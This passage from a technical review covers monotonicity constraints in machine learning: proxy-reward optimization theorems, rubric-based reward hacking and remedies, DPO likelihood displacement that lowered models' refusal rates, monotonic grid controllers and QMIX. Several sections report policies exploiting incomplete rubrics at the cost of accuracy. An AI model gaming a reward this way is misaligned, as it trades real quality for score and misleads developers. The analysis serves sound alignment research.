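- The system keeps optimizing until the reward gets as close as possible to its highest attainable value, or grows without limit if there is no highest value.

Under these assumptions, if the system settles in a final state, every attribute that the reward leaves out is at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the reward includes. This would raise the reward, so the state couldn't have been final.

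A state with some attributes at their floors isn't necessarily bad, so the main theorem adds a condition called compactness. For any level of utility, the feasible states that are at least that good must form a closed, bounded set. Roughly, a big enough change in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if this condition holds and the floor of an ignored attribute is low enough, optimizing the reward eventually pushes true utility below any given level. They also prove that without compactness, this result fails for at least one such reward.

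Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example in which utility is x + y, the reward is x alone, and a state is feasible if 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Utility is highest when x and y are both about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. If neither attribute can go below zero, maximizing the reward leads to x at about 4.25 and y = 0, so utility is about 4.25. This is worse than a starting state of (3, 3), where utility is 6, but slightly better than one of (2, 2), where it is 4.

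Now suppose that y can fall to −10. The system ends at x = 4.32 and y = −10, so the total is −5.68. Lowering y by the last ten units raised x by only 0.07 units, but the reward doesn't include y, so even a tiny gain in x increases the reward.

Neth objects that the theorem predicts harm only if the floor is low enough. In the first version of the example, the floor at zero prevents most of the damage. Neth also objects that the compactness condition excludes every utility function with a lower limit, although optimizing an incomplete reward can clearly cause harm even with such a limit.

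Neth proposes a condition that is easier to judge. Suppose the reward ignores some attribute that is above its floor today, and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor would be worse than today's state. Complete optimization then leaves people worse off than they started, whether or not utility has a lower limit. For a medical chatbot, the attribute might be factual accuracy, since an answer with no accuracy would be worse than today's answers, however thorough it was.

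Both arguments describe the end of the process, and training usually stops long before that. They also require a trade-off, so the theorem doesn't apply if a policy can improve what the reward counts without giving up anything else. For a language model, the scarce resource behind the trade-off could be the length of a response, the reader's attention or the capacity of a small network. Mahmoud and colleagues found that completeness improved while accuracy, relevance and conciseness got worse, which is the direction the theorem predicts. But their results don't show that the policy was limited by a fixed budget.

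An auditor can't find this problem by checking signs, because the theorem already assumes a reward that never decreases when something people value increases.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest holding the attributes missing from the reward constant, or regularly replacing the reward with one that covers whatever people currently care about most. They prove that a system that does both reaches the best feasible state. Neth replies that this would require measuring every attribute and how much each one matters, and that developers use incomplete rewards because they can't measure all of this.

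### Rewards with diminishing returns

Another approach is to make high scores worth less. A concave reward does this, and Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derived a particular version for reward models that developers fit to people's comparisons. In such a model, the difference between two scores determines the probability p that people prefer one response to the other. Wang and colleagues compare each response with a reference answer and replace its score r with

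u = log σ(r − r_ref),

where σ is the sigmoid function and r_ref is the reference answer's score. The result is log p, the logarithm of the probability that people prefer the response to the reference answer. For helpfulness, they set r_ref so that about 85% of the original model's responses score lower.

Suppose one response beats the reference answer 99% of the time and another beats it 99.9% of the time. People would hardly notice the difference. If the usual penalty for drifting from the original model has strength 1, training on the raw scores multiplies the odds of the better response relative to the other by about ten. Training on the transformed scores multiplies them by only 1.01, so it pushes the policy much less toward extreme scores, where reward models are often unreliable.

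The transformation also limits how much a high score on one quality can make up for a low score on another. Suppose response C has a 90% chance of beating the reference for helpfulness and a 90% chance for harmlessness, while response D has a 99% chance for one and 45% for the other. The raw scores add up to the same total, so training on them doesn't favor either response. Adding the transformed scores is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, which gives 0.81 for C and 0.45 for D.

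Because no probability exceeds 1, a response's total can't be higher than its worst transformed score. If the response has a 1% chance of counting as harmless, even perfect helpfulness can't raise the product of its probabilities above 0.01. A high score can still partly make up for a lower one, since a response with probabilities of 100% and 82% would beat C.

In experiments with small models, the transformed rewards gave better combinations of helpfulness and harmlessness than the raw ones at every penalty strength, as measured by a separate evaluator model. The transformation slows the exploitation of high scores, but the transformed reward still strictly increases with every score, so the theorem about omitted qualities still applies.

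Capping the total reward isn't enough either, because a policy can still make up for failing a vital criterion by meeting easy ones. The rubric rewards in both clinical experiments already lay between 0 and 1, and the policies still exploited them.

### A threshold for each score

Capping each score separately does more. In Neth's example, this means replacing the reward x with min(x, 3). The capped reward is still monotonic but not strictly increasing, which breaks one of the theorem's assumptions. A system that starts from (2, 2) can move to (3, 2), where the total is 5, and then gains no reward by raising x further. However, it also loses no reward if y falls, so (3, 0) earns the same reward with a total of only 3.

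Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) presented an early version for language models in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They looked for the threshold on each component score beyond which a higher score no longer meant a better response, then used constrained training to keep the scores from exceeding those thresholds. The thresholds depended on how the scores correlated with one another, so a developer can't set each one separately and expect it to hold when the scores are combined.

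Capping a score at a threshold keeps the reward monotonic, because any excess adds no reward. Penalizing scores above the threshold discourages exploitation more strongly, but it breaks monotonicity, since a response can then lose reward by improving on one score.

### Changing the criteria

The policy can also exploit a rubric because the rubric never changes. A policy that opens every answer with a bulleted summary will satisfy "well organized" on every prompt and at every training step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) therefore removed a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each step. All responses to the same prompt were scored on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards were still comparable.

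In one study, models were trained on rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, while a stronger model tracked their quality on other benchmarks. In science, the 8-billion-parameter model fell 21.5 points from its peak when trained on full rubrics, 18.0 points with 30% dropout, and 16.4 points with 50% dropout. With dropout, average scores late in training were up to 7 points higher in science and up to 3 points higher in medicine. Each setting had only one run, but at least one dropout rate helped at each of three model sizes in both subjects.

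Dropout slows the decline without removing its cause. In the emergency example, dropping half of the criteria cuts Answer A's expected points from 8 to 4 and Answer B's from 7 to 3.5, so A remains ahead on average. Yang and colleagues suggest that the random changes keep any single trick from reliably earning a high reward, but they offer this as an intuition, not an established explanation.

Dropping criteria at random works less well when some are near-duplicates. If three criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, at least one remains 87.5% of the time. Dropping similar criteria together improved the results further. Giving more weight to the criteria on which responses differed most did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged. This is the second case here in which reweighting failed.

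*RubricArmor* revises the rubric before training to fill gaps in it. One model writes a response that meets every criterion but has a serious defect, and another model confirms the defect. A third revises the rubric to catch it, and the cycle repeats up to seven times. Scoring with the revised rubrics identified the better of two responses 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a language model had written directly. Policies trained on the revised rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons. This is the only remedy here that adds missing qualities to a rubric, but it finds only the defects that the first model produces.

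Another remedy is to improve the scores themselves. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (July 2025) trains one network both to predict which of two responses people prefer and to rate attributes such as correctness. Both tasks use the same internal features. The paper reports that learning the attributes made the preference score harder to exploit on unfamiliar prompts, and that learning the comparisons improved the attribute ratings. Comparisons can also reflect qualities missing from the list of attributes. But if the attribute scores are added up, a high score on one can still offset a low score on another.

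The simplest remedy is to stop training when quality starts to fall, which Neth also recommends. This requires a measure of quality other than the reward, because the reward keeps rising. Mahmoud and colleagues found one that doesn't require an outside judge. They had the policy write responses with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely the same policy was to write those responses without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the criteria unprompted. In every run, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, and with the weak judge this happened well before the end of training.

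This signal also depends on the rubric, so it can't detect problems with qualities that the rubric omits. In the medical run with the accurate judge, the signal kept improving until near the end of training, but once the panel no longer saw the rubric, it preferred the original model to the one trained in that run.

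## Whether training on a preference moves the model the right way

The constraints so far apply to a finished function, such as a reward that never falls when one of its scores rises. A similar constraint, called monotonicity of learning, can apply to training. If a person reports preferring response y to response z, the trained model should rate y no lower than it would have without that report. Giving every term in a reward the right sign doesn't guarantee this property, and the most common training methods guarantee only a weak version of it.

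### Learning from comparisons

Most of these methods use the Bradley-Terry model from 1952. It gives each response a score s and models the probability that a person prefers response y to response z as σ(s_y − s_z), where σ is the sigmoid function. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%, and if y scores 1 higher than z, it is about 73%.

RLHF trains the policy on a reward model's scores, with a penalty of strength β for drifting from the original model, π_ref. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the separate reward model. The best policy π for any reward r satisfies

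r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x),

where Z depends only on the prompt x. Z therefore cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. Direct preference optimization (DPO) puts the remaining term into the Bradley-Terry model and trains the policy to minimize

−log σ( β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] − β log [π(z|x) / π_ref(z|x)] ).

Rafailov and colleagues describe each step as raising the probability of the preferred response, y, and lowering that of the other, z. But the loss depends only on the gap between two terms, each of which is β times the log of a response's probability relative to the reference model. If y becomes twice as likely as under the reference model and z half as likely, the gap is β log 4. The gap and the loss are the same if y becomes half as likely and z an eighth as likely.

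### How a preferred response can lose

Training a model on a preference can lower the score of the preferred item. *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with one shared parameter, w. Video a has the score w, video b has the score 2w, and video c has a separate score. A user reports preferring a to b. The lead of a over b is w − 2w = −w, so training can increase it only by lowering w, which is also a's score.

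| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Score of a (w) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Score of b (2w) | 2 | 1 |
| Lead of a over b | −1 | −0.5 |
| Score of c | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The lead improved, as the user asked, but a lost half its score and dropped below c, which the user never mentioned.

Language models share billions of parameters between responses. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, worked out when the same thing happens to them. Let g_y and g_z be the gradients of the two log-probabilities, which give the directions in parameter space that raise each one fastest. A small DPO step on this pair changes the log-probabilities by about

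C(|g_y|² − g_y · g_z) for y and C(g_y · g_z − |g_z|²) for z,

with C > 0. The gap changes by C|g_y − g_z|², which is never negative. But y becomes less likely whenever g_y · g_z is larger than |g_y|². In the video example, the gradients of the scores are 1 and 2, so a changes by −C and b by −2C. Yuan and colleagues often found a larger gradient for the rejected response, which makes it more likely that both fall. Both can also rise, which is a problem if the rejected response is unsafe.

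When both probabilities fall, other responses must become more likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call the fall "likelihood displacement". They trained small models on one prompt at a time, with one-word responses. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely.

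Their explanation is geometric. The model scores each word by taking the dot product of the word's vector and the hidden state, and training moves the hidden state along the preferred word's vector minus the rejected word's. Suppose training prefers "No" to "Never" and, with invented numbers, "No" is (2, 1), "Never" is (3, 2) and "Yes" is (−2, 0). "No" minus "Never" is (−1, −1). Adding this to the hidden state changes the score of "No" by −3, "Never" by −5 and "Yes" by +2. The subtraction cancels most of what the two negative words have in common, and the remaining vector points towards "Yes".

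The same effect can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues trained two models to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of each model's own responses. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so training mostly taught the models to prefer one refusal to another. The refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%.

Razin and colleagues could predict which pairs would cause the largest falls. These were the pairs with the highest values of H_y · H_z − |H_y|², where H_y and H_z are the sums of the hidden states along each response. This is the condition from Yuan and colleagues with hidden states in place of gradients. Training on the 5% of pairs with the lowest values (after adjusting for length) raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but refusal rates dropped again above that,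 so the remedy discards most of the data.

### What the standard methods guarantee

Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025), in *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment*, looked for guarantees that hold across methods. They first ran DPO with the UltraFeedback dataset on six Llama 3 models, three base and three instruction-tuned, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They recorded how each training step changed the scores of the preferred and rejected responses. Both scores sometimes moved in the wrong direction. They plotted the changes without counting them, so the experiment shows that the preferred response's score can fall but not how often. The base models behaved somewhat better, though not consistently.

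People might mean several different properties by monotonicity. A local property concerns adding a preference report with a tiny weight when the model is already at a minimum of its loss. A global property covers any number of added or strengthened reports.

| Version | After a report that y is better than z | Sufficient condition |
|---|---|---|
| Gap, local | The lead of y over z doesn't shrink | A strict minimum and a loss that always favors a larger lead |
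| Gap, global | The same, for any number of reports | Also a convex loss with strongly convex regularization, as with linear scores |
| Individual score | The score of y doesn't fall and that of z doesn't rise | A demanding matrix condition, described below |
| Individual probability | y doesn't become less likely, nor z more likely | The lead of y over every other response doesn't shrink |

Their main theorem proves the local gap version for a broad family of methods that includes DPO. It has these assumptions:

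- The scores change smoothly with the parameters.
- The loss depends on a pair of responses only through the gap between their scores, and is twice continuously differentiable, as is any regularization.
- The strongest possible report in favor of y always pushes the gap up, however large it already is.
- The model is at a strict minimum, where the loss curves upwards in every direction, and some change in the parameters would change the gap.

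The proof tracks how the minimum moves. Let g be the gradient of the gap and H the matrix of second derivatives of the loss.

1. At the minimum, the gradient of the loss is zero.
2. A new report with weight ε adds −εαg to that gradient, where α is positive because the report favors a larger gap.
3. To bring the gradient back to zero, the parameters must move by about εαH⁻¹g.
4. The gap therefore changes by about εα gᵀH⁻¹g. This is positive because the loss curves upwards in every direction.

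For the score of y alone, step 4 gives εα g_yᵀH⁻¹(g_y − g_z), where g_y and g_z are now the gradients of the scores. This can be negative. To rule that out for every pair, Bareilles and colleagues require that, in a matrix with one row and one column for every possible response, each diagonal entry be at least as large as any other entry in its row. They consider this condition highly unlikely to hold for a language model because it has so many possible responses.

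IPO and SLiC, two well-known alternatives to DPO, don't meet the assumptions. IPO minimizes (1 − gap)², so training on a report in favor of y shrinks a gap of 3 towards 1. SLiC uses max(0, 1 − gap), which never pushes the gap down but falls outside the theorem because it has a kink at 1. The framework also leaves out methods whose loss depends on more than the gap, including DPO-Positive and Cal-DPO, which are designed to stop the preferred response from becoming less likely.

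The assumption of a strict minimum is probably the least realistic. A model with billions of parameters can usually fit the same comparisons in many ways, and training often stops before it reaches any minimum. A second result doesn't need this assumption. Without regularization, a small enough training step on a single comparison always widens its gap, wherever the model starts, provided the gap has a nonzero gradient. But real steps combine many comparisons, and the other comparisons can cancel the improvement.

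### Models that keep the stronger guarantee

The original Bradley-Terry model, which gives every item its own score, satisfies individual-score monotonicity, but it can't generalize. With the usual regularization, a video that nobody has compared gets a score of zero, even if users love everything else on its channel.

Fageot and colleagues wanted a model that generalizes and keeps this guarantee. Each item has a list of features, called an embedding, and its score is a weighted sum of them. An optional penalty pulls the scores of similar items together. Their sufficient condition concerns the matrix of dot products between embeddings. For any positive number λ, adding λ to each diagonal entry and inverting the result must give a matrix with no positive off-diagonal entries, in which each diagonal entry exceeds the combined size of the other entries in its row. They call embeddings that meet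 this condition diffusion embeddings, because a comparison then acts like a heat pump between two items. Its effect spreads to similar items but never lowers the preferred item's score.

Videos a and b fail the test. Their features are 1 and 2, so with λ = 0.1 the second row of the inverse is proportional to (−2, 1.1), and the diagonal entry, 1.1, is smaller in magnitude than −2. Category features, such as a video's channel, pass the test. If a video's score is its channel's score plus an adjustment of its own, training on a preference for one video can also raise the scores of the channel's other videos, but it never lowers the preferred video's score.

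The guarantee makes models much less flexible. A model with a single numerical feature and no similarity penalty keeps the guarantee only if all positive values of the feature are equal and all negative values are equal. Such a model could use whether a video is long, but not its length in minutes. Combining features can also break the guarantee. Fageot and colleagues give an example with five items and two ways of grouping them, each of which keeps the guarantee when used alone. When a model uses both, a preference for one item over another can lower the preferred item's score.

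For a given set of comparisons and similarities, a developer can repair any embedding by giving each item its own score and shrinking the shared features enough. But shrinking the features also reduces how much the model learns about items that nobody has compared.

In tests with random embeddings, the condition usually held when features outnumbered items and rarely held when items greatly outnumbered features. Language models are an extreme case of items outnumbering features, since the number of possible responses grows exponentially with length. On synthetic data, adding categories greatly reduced the number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy, though this was a favorable test because the data came from the same kind of model.

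### Auditing feedback

Without individual monotonicity, an auditor can't tell from a log of feedback how that feedback changed the model. The experiment by Razin and colleagues shows that training can make preferred responses less likely, even when every label is correct. So an auditor who finds thousands of comparisons in favor of a polite refusal can't conclude that training made polite refusals more common. The auditor has to measure the probabilities before and after training, and also check which responses became more likely.

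Annotators may also have a reason to lie. In the video example, a user who wants a to stay above c would do better to say they prefer b, because that raises w. Fageot and colleagues compare this to tactical voting, and add that users might ask to withdraw honest reports that backfired. A paid annotator who labels a few hundred of the comparisons used to train a large model could hardly work out which lies would help. The incentive seems more realistic on a platform where users can watch the scores change.

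### Do only relative probabilities matter?

Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy, so a falling score means nothing by itself. This argument doesn't extend to probabilities, which can't all fall together because they must sum to one.

*From $r$ to $Q^*$* (2024) argues that the probabilities of preferred responses should fall too. The average of log(π/π_ref) over the original model's responses is negative whenever the trained model differs from the original. For example, if the original chooses between two responses with equal probability and the trained model chooses them 80% and 20% of the time, the average is −0.22, even though one response became more likely. Developers often fine-tune the original model on the preferred responses before DPO, which makes those responses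 typical of its output, so their average log-probability has to fall.

A drop in the probability of a preferred response can also correct an error. According to *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a DPO step makes a response more likely when it wins comparisons more often than the model implies. If a response wins 60% of its comparisons but the model implies 80%, it should become less likely, even though people usually prefer it.

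Razin and colleagues accept that displacement is often harmless, for example when probability moves from "Yes" to "yes". The harm depends on where the probability goes. Few responses to a math problem are correct, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several studies in which DPO made models worse at math and reasoning. The gap between preferred and rejected responses is enough for a system that ranks a fixed list, but a language model can produce responses that nobody compared.

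### Fixes and tests in 2026

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences*, trace displacement partly to the penalty for drifting from the original model. If t is a response's new probability divided by its old one, the standard penalty uses t log t, which is lowest at t = 0.37. DPO's loss involves only the responses in the dataset, and it stays the same if the penalty applies only to them. With the penalty restricted this way, the best policy gives each of them at most 37% of its original probability, as long as some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward. Their method, SquaredPO, uses (log t)²/2, which is lowest at t = 1. They prove that a minimum at 1 or above is necessary to prevent displacement, but not that it is sufficient.

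In one experiment, Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained to summarize Reddit posts with DPO and with SquaredPO, in four passes over the data. Preferred summaries became less likely under both methods, but the drop was much smaller under SquaredPO. Of the preferred summaries whose likelihood fell in the first pass, 99.63% became less likely in every later pass under DPO, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO. With a smaller Qwen model and other data, the figures were 35.57% and 1.64%, so the near-universal decline under DPO doesn't occur in every setting.

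| Passes through the data | DPO, win rate against the original model | SquaredPO, win rate against the original model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

SquaredPO avoided DPO's collapse but barely improved on the original model, possibly because of how it scores responses. The score is (log t)/t, where t is the response's probability divided by its probability before training. This score rises only until t reaches about 2.7. Beyond that point, making a preferred response even more likely worsens the loss. Pipano and colleagues used settings that are standard for DPO, so tuning them for SquaredPO might improve the result.

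*ACPO* (2026) treats the two responses differently to protect the preferred one, and tests this on models that also take images. Under DPO, the preferred response's implicit reward (its DPO score without the Z term) rose and then fell to about 2, while the rejected response's fell to −25. ACPO kept the preferred response's reward much higher, but the final gap between the two rewards was about 27 with either method, so a developer who tracked only the gap would have seen almost no difference between the methods.

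The simplest fix is to add a term to the loss that directly rewards making the preferred response more likely. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) used such a term and reports that it largely suppressed the decline, but did not include a comparison run without the term. In Razin and colleagues' safety experiment, a similar term prevented the drop in refusals but raised them less than filtering the data did. Preventing displacement may not make a model better overall. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* cites a 2026 comparison by Li in which none of 20 DPO variants outperformed the original after correction for multiple tests.

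## Monotonic policies, value functions and the sign of an agent's reward

A chatbot's reward usually scores one response. An agent takes many actions, each of which affects the situation it faces next, so it is harder to predict how a sign constraint will affect its behavior. Researchers have applied such constraints to agents' policies and to their forecasts of future reward. The sign of the reward also matters, because it can determine whether an agent gets more reward by finishing a task or by prolonging it.

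### Power-grid controllers

The generators on a power grid turn in step, at a frequency of 50 or 60 cycles per second. When demand exceeds supply, they slow down and the frequency falls, and the reverse happens when supply exceeds demand. Large deviations from the normal frequency can lead to blackouts. Solar farms and batteries connect to the grid through inverters, electronic devices that can quickly change their power output to counter a deviation. A common rule, called droop control, makes the change in power proportional to the deviation in frequency.

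Cui, Jiang and Zhang (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control*, looked for a better rule. Each inverter measures the frequency deviation ω at its own location and cuts its output by u(ω), or raises it if u(ω) is negative. A small neural network computes u. By design, u never falls as ω rises, and u(0) = 0.

A simplified case with one generator shows why this keeps the grid stable. Let δ be the angle by which the generator runs ahead of the rest of the grid. Then

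dδ/dt = ω and M dω/dt = −Dω − u(ω) − B sin δ,

where M is the generator's inertia, D its natural damping and B the strength of its connection. Define the energy

V = ½Mω² + B(1 − cos δ).

The first part is energy of motion, and the second is like the energy in a stretched spring. Differentiating V and substituting the two equations gives

dV/dt = −Dω² − ωu(ω).

Since u(ω) has the same sign as ω, the product ωu(ω) is never negative. The energy therefore falls whenever the frequency is off target, and the oscillation dies out. A controller whose output has the wrong sign at some deviations could add energy faster than the damping removes it.

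So far the argument has used only the sign of u. Monotonicity matters when supply and demand stay unequal and the grid settles at some other deviation, ω*. The controller's contribution then becomes −(ω − ω*)(u(ω) − u(ω*)), which is at most zero for every possible ω* exactly when u is non-decreasing. Monotonicity also ensures that the grid has at most one resting frequency, because the total response of the controllers and the damping strictly rises with ω*.

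### What the stability proof assumes

The full proof covers a whole network and shows that deviations shrink exponentially. It relies on a standard model of the grid, whose assumptions Jiang, Cui and colleagues (2022), in *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Frequency Control*, list for a related controller:

- Power lines have no resistance, so they lose no power.
- The voltage at each location has a constant magnitude.
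- Reactive power, which flows back and forth without doing useful work, has no effect on the voltage angles.
- At rest, the angles at connected locations differ by less than 90 degrees.

The proof doesn't depend on the grid's layout or on the values of the inertia, damping or line strengths. An operator can therefore get those values wrong without losing the guarantee, as long as the equations have the right form and the grid has a resting point.

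Cui and colleagues state that the grid settles from any starting point at which connected angles differ by less than 90 degrees. Falling energy doesn't quite guarantee this, because a generator that starts fast enough can push its angle more than 90 degrees from a connected one before the damping and the controller slow it down, and the energy argument no longer applies beyond that point.

### Building and testing the controller

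For positive deviations, the network adds up ReLU units that switch on one after another:

u(ω) = q₁ ReLU(ω) + q₂ ReLU(ω − b₂) + q₃ ReLU(ω − b₃) + …, with 0 ≤ b₂ ≤ b₃ ≤ …

The slope after each threshold is the sum of the weights so far, so the curve never falls if q₁, q₁ + q₂, q₁ + q₂ + q₃ and so on are all at least zero. For example, weights of 2, −1.5 and 1 give slopes of 2, 0.5 and 1.5. The negative weight lets the curve flatten, which a ReLU network with only nonnegative weights can't do. Training adjusts the slopes, keeping them nonnegative, and computes each weight as the difference between neighboring slopes. A mirrored set of units handles negative deviations, and a final step caps the response at the inverter's limits.

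Cui and colleagues tested the controllers on a simulation of the New England grid with 39 locations and 10 generators. The cost combined the largest frequency deviation with the size of the adjustments. On average, it was 11.4% lower than with the best linear rule and 5.4% lower than with the same kind of monotonic network trained by a standard reinforcement learning method. The training method therefore accounts for part of the gain.

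Cui and colleagues also trained an ordinary network with no constraints. Its training loss leveled off normally, but when it controlled the grid, the frequency oscillated wildly. They explain that training can check only a finite number of starting points. Each training run also simulated just two seconds, so a slowly growing oscillation might have added little to the loss. The tests used a more detailed model of the generators than the proof does, which suggests that the monotonic design tolerates some error in the equations.

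A controller of this type limits deviations but can leave the frequency slightly off target. *Structured Neural-PI Control for Networked Systems* (Cui, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) adds a second increasing curve that responds to the accumulated error, so the adjustment keeps growing until the error is gone. The proof also covers other networks, such as a line of vehicles that must reach the same speed, if each part satisfies a condition called passivity. Roughly, a passive part can't release more energy than it has received and stored. In experiments on vehicles and power grids, the control cost of recovering from a disturbance was at least 30% lower than with optimized linear controllers, and unconstrained neural networks were often unstable.

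A monotonic controller doesn't make the whole system monotonic. In the equations above, pushing a generator ahead now makes the grid pull it back later. The corner checks in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* require the whole system to be monotonic, so a monotonic controller alone isn't enough to justify them.

### Combining the forecasts of a team

A monotonicity constraint can also help several agents act as a team. Suppose eight agents share one reward and each has ten possible actions. Together they have 100 million joint actions, too many to compare at every step, and in many applications they can't communicate while they act. So each agent needs a way to choose its own action from what it can observe.

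*QMIX* (2018) gives each agent a its own network, which computes a value Qₐ for each of its actions. During training, a mixing network combines the values of the chosen actions into a forecast of the team's total future reward, Q_tot. The mixing network must satisfy

∂Q_tot/∂Qₐ ≥ 0 for every agent a.

If each agent switches to the action with its own highest value, no Qₐ falls, so Q_tot can't fall either. The agents' separate choices therefore maximize Q_tot, and finding them takes 80 evaluations instead of 100 million. After training, the agents no longer need the mixing network.

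Other networks take the full state of the environment as input and produce the mixing weights, and taking the absolute value of each weight keeps it nonnegative. The state can affect those weights in any way, so Q_tot doesn't have to be monotonic in the state. An earlier method, VDN, just added the agents' values. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2020) compared QMIX with VDN on small battles in the video game StarCraft II, where each agent controls one unit. QMIX won more often, especially on the harder maps.

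### A game that QMIX gets wrong

The constraint assumes that each agent can rank its own actions without knowing what the others will do. *QTRAN* (2019) tests QMIX on a game where this assumption is false. Two agents each choose A, B or C and receive a shared payoff. The table gives the payoffs, with QMIX's learned values in brackets.

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B | Agent 2 plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
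| Agent 1 plays A | 8 (−8.08) | −12 (−8.08) | −12 (−8.08) |
| Agent 1 plays B | −12 (−8.08) | 0 (0.01) | 0 (0.03) |
| Agent 1 plays C | −12 (−8.08) | 0 (0.01) | 0 (0.02) |

The best joint action is for both agents to play A. But A is agent 1's best action only if agent 2 also plays it, and its worst otherwise, so no monotonic mixing network can fit all nine payoffs. If Q₁(A) is at least as high as Q₁(B), the forecast for (A, B) must be at least as high as the forecast for (B, B), although the payoffs are −12 and 0. If Q₁(B) is higher, the forecast for (B, A) must be at least as high as the forecast for (A, A), although the payoffs are −12 and 8.

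QMIX learned roughly the same value for all five joint actions that include A. Their average payoff is (8 − 4 × 12) / 5 = −8, close to the learned value of −8.08. Both agents therefore avoided A and earned 0 instead of 8. The agents chose actions at random throughout training and tried every combination many times, so too little exploration wasn't the cause.

*Weighted QMIX* (Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues, 2020) uses this game to argue that even the best monotonic fit can pick the wrong action. The argument is right in general but not for these payoffs. A forecast of 8 for (A, A) and −6 for everything else is monotonic and picks the right action, with a total squared error of 8 × 6² = 288. A forecast of −8 wherever an agent plays A and 0 elsewhere picks the wrong action, and its error is higher, at 16² + 4 × 4² = 320. Training therefore missed a better fit that picks the right action. If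 the top payoff were 6 instead of 8, the fit with the wrong action would have the lower error, 259 against 288, and even perfect training would pick the wrong action.

### Giving the best action more weight

These errors count every joint action equally, but the agents mainly need an accurate forecast for the best one. Weighted QMIX therefore gives the other joint actions less weight. In the version of the game with a top payoff of 6, halving their weight reduces the error of the right choice from 288 to 144, which is now below the error of the wrong choice, which falls from 259 to 216. Rashid and colleagues prove that a small enough weight always leads to the best joint action if the fit is exact.

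In practice, nobody knows in advance which joint action is best. One version of Weighted QMIX gives full weight to any joint action whose value the current forecast underestimates. A second network, with no monotonicity constraint, supplies better estimates of future reward. In a hunting task where a lone attempt to catch the prey carried a 2-point penalty, QMIX never learned a policy with a positive total, but both versions of Weighted QMIX solved the task. They were also more robust than QMIX to heavy random exploration in StarCraft. But on one difficult map they did worse than QMIX, partly because of how Rashid and colleagues built the second network.

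*QTRAN* instead trains an unrestricted forecast alongside a simple sum of the agents' values. The sum must match the forecast for the chosen joint action and be at least as high for all others. In the matrix game, both agents correctly chose A, but the sum for (A, B) was 6.13 when the payoff was −12. An auditor could easily misread the agents' values, which determine each agent's action but don't reliably forecast what other joint actions would earn.

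### When the constraint helps

Many researchers tried to relax QMIX's monotonicity constraint and reported better results. Hu, Harding and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found that much of the improvement came from other settings, such as the optimizer. With better settings, QMIX's win rate on one very hard StarCraft map rose from 0% to 100%. They then tuned each method in the same way and compared the methods on the harder maps.

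| Method | How it combines the agents' values | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| VDN | Plain sum | 91.2% |
| QMIX | Any monotonic function | 94.9% |
| QPLEX | Monotonic only in each action's advantage over the alternatives | 92.5% |
| Weighted QMIX | Monotonic, with help from an unrestricted network | 90.5% |
| LICA | No constraint | 29.2% |

LICA's low score is weak evidence that the constraint helps, because LICA also differs from the other methods in other ways. Hu and colleagues ran a cleaner test on two methods that don't need monotonicity to choose actions. They removed only the absolute value that keeps the mixing weights nonnegative, and the agents learned more slowly with both methods. The constraint probably helped for the same reason that a true constraint helps when data is scarce.

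StarCraft suits the monotonicity constraint because most of the reward is for damage to enemy units, which is close to a sum of what each agent contributes. Hu and colleagues conclude that QMIX works well on "purely cooperative" tasks, which they define as tasks where raising one agent's value never lowers another's. That is nearly the same as assuming monotonicity, so the definition doesn't help a developer recognize such a task in advance.

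They also show that changing the reward can make a task suitable for QMIX. In a similar game with a top payoff of 12, QMIX again chose the wrong action. When they reduced the penalty for failing to coordinate from −12 to −0.5, it chose the right one. The best joint action is the same in both games, but agents trained on the smaller penalty have less reason to avoid a failed attempt, which would be a problem if such failures do real damage.

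*ConcaveQ* (2023) replaces monotonic mixing with concave mixing, which lets the team's value fall as one agent's value rises. According to *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024), QTRAN can outperform VDN and QMIX on some tasks, but newer methods often outperform QTRAN. A developer still has to decide whether an agent's best action depends on what its teammates do at the same moment, because QMIX's constraint does not hold in that case.

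### A critic with fixed signs

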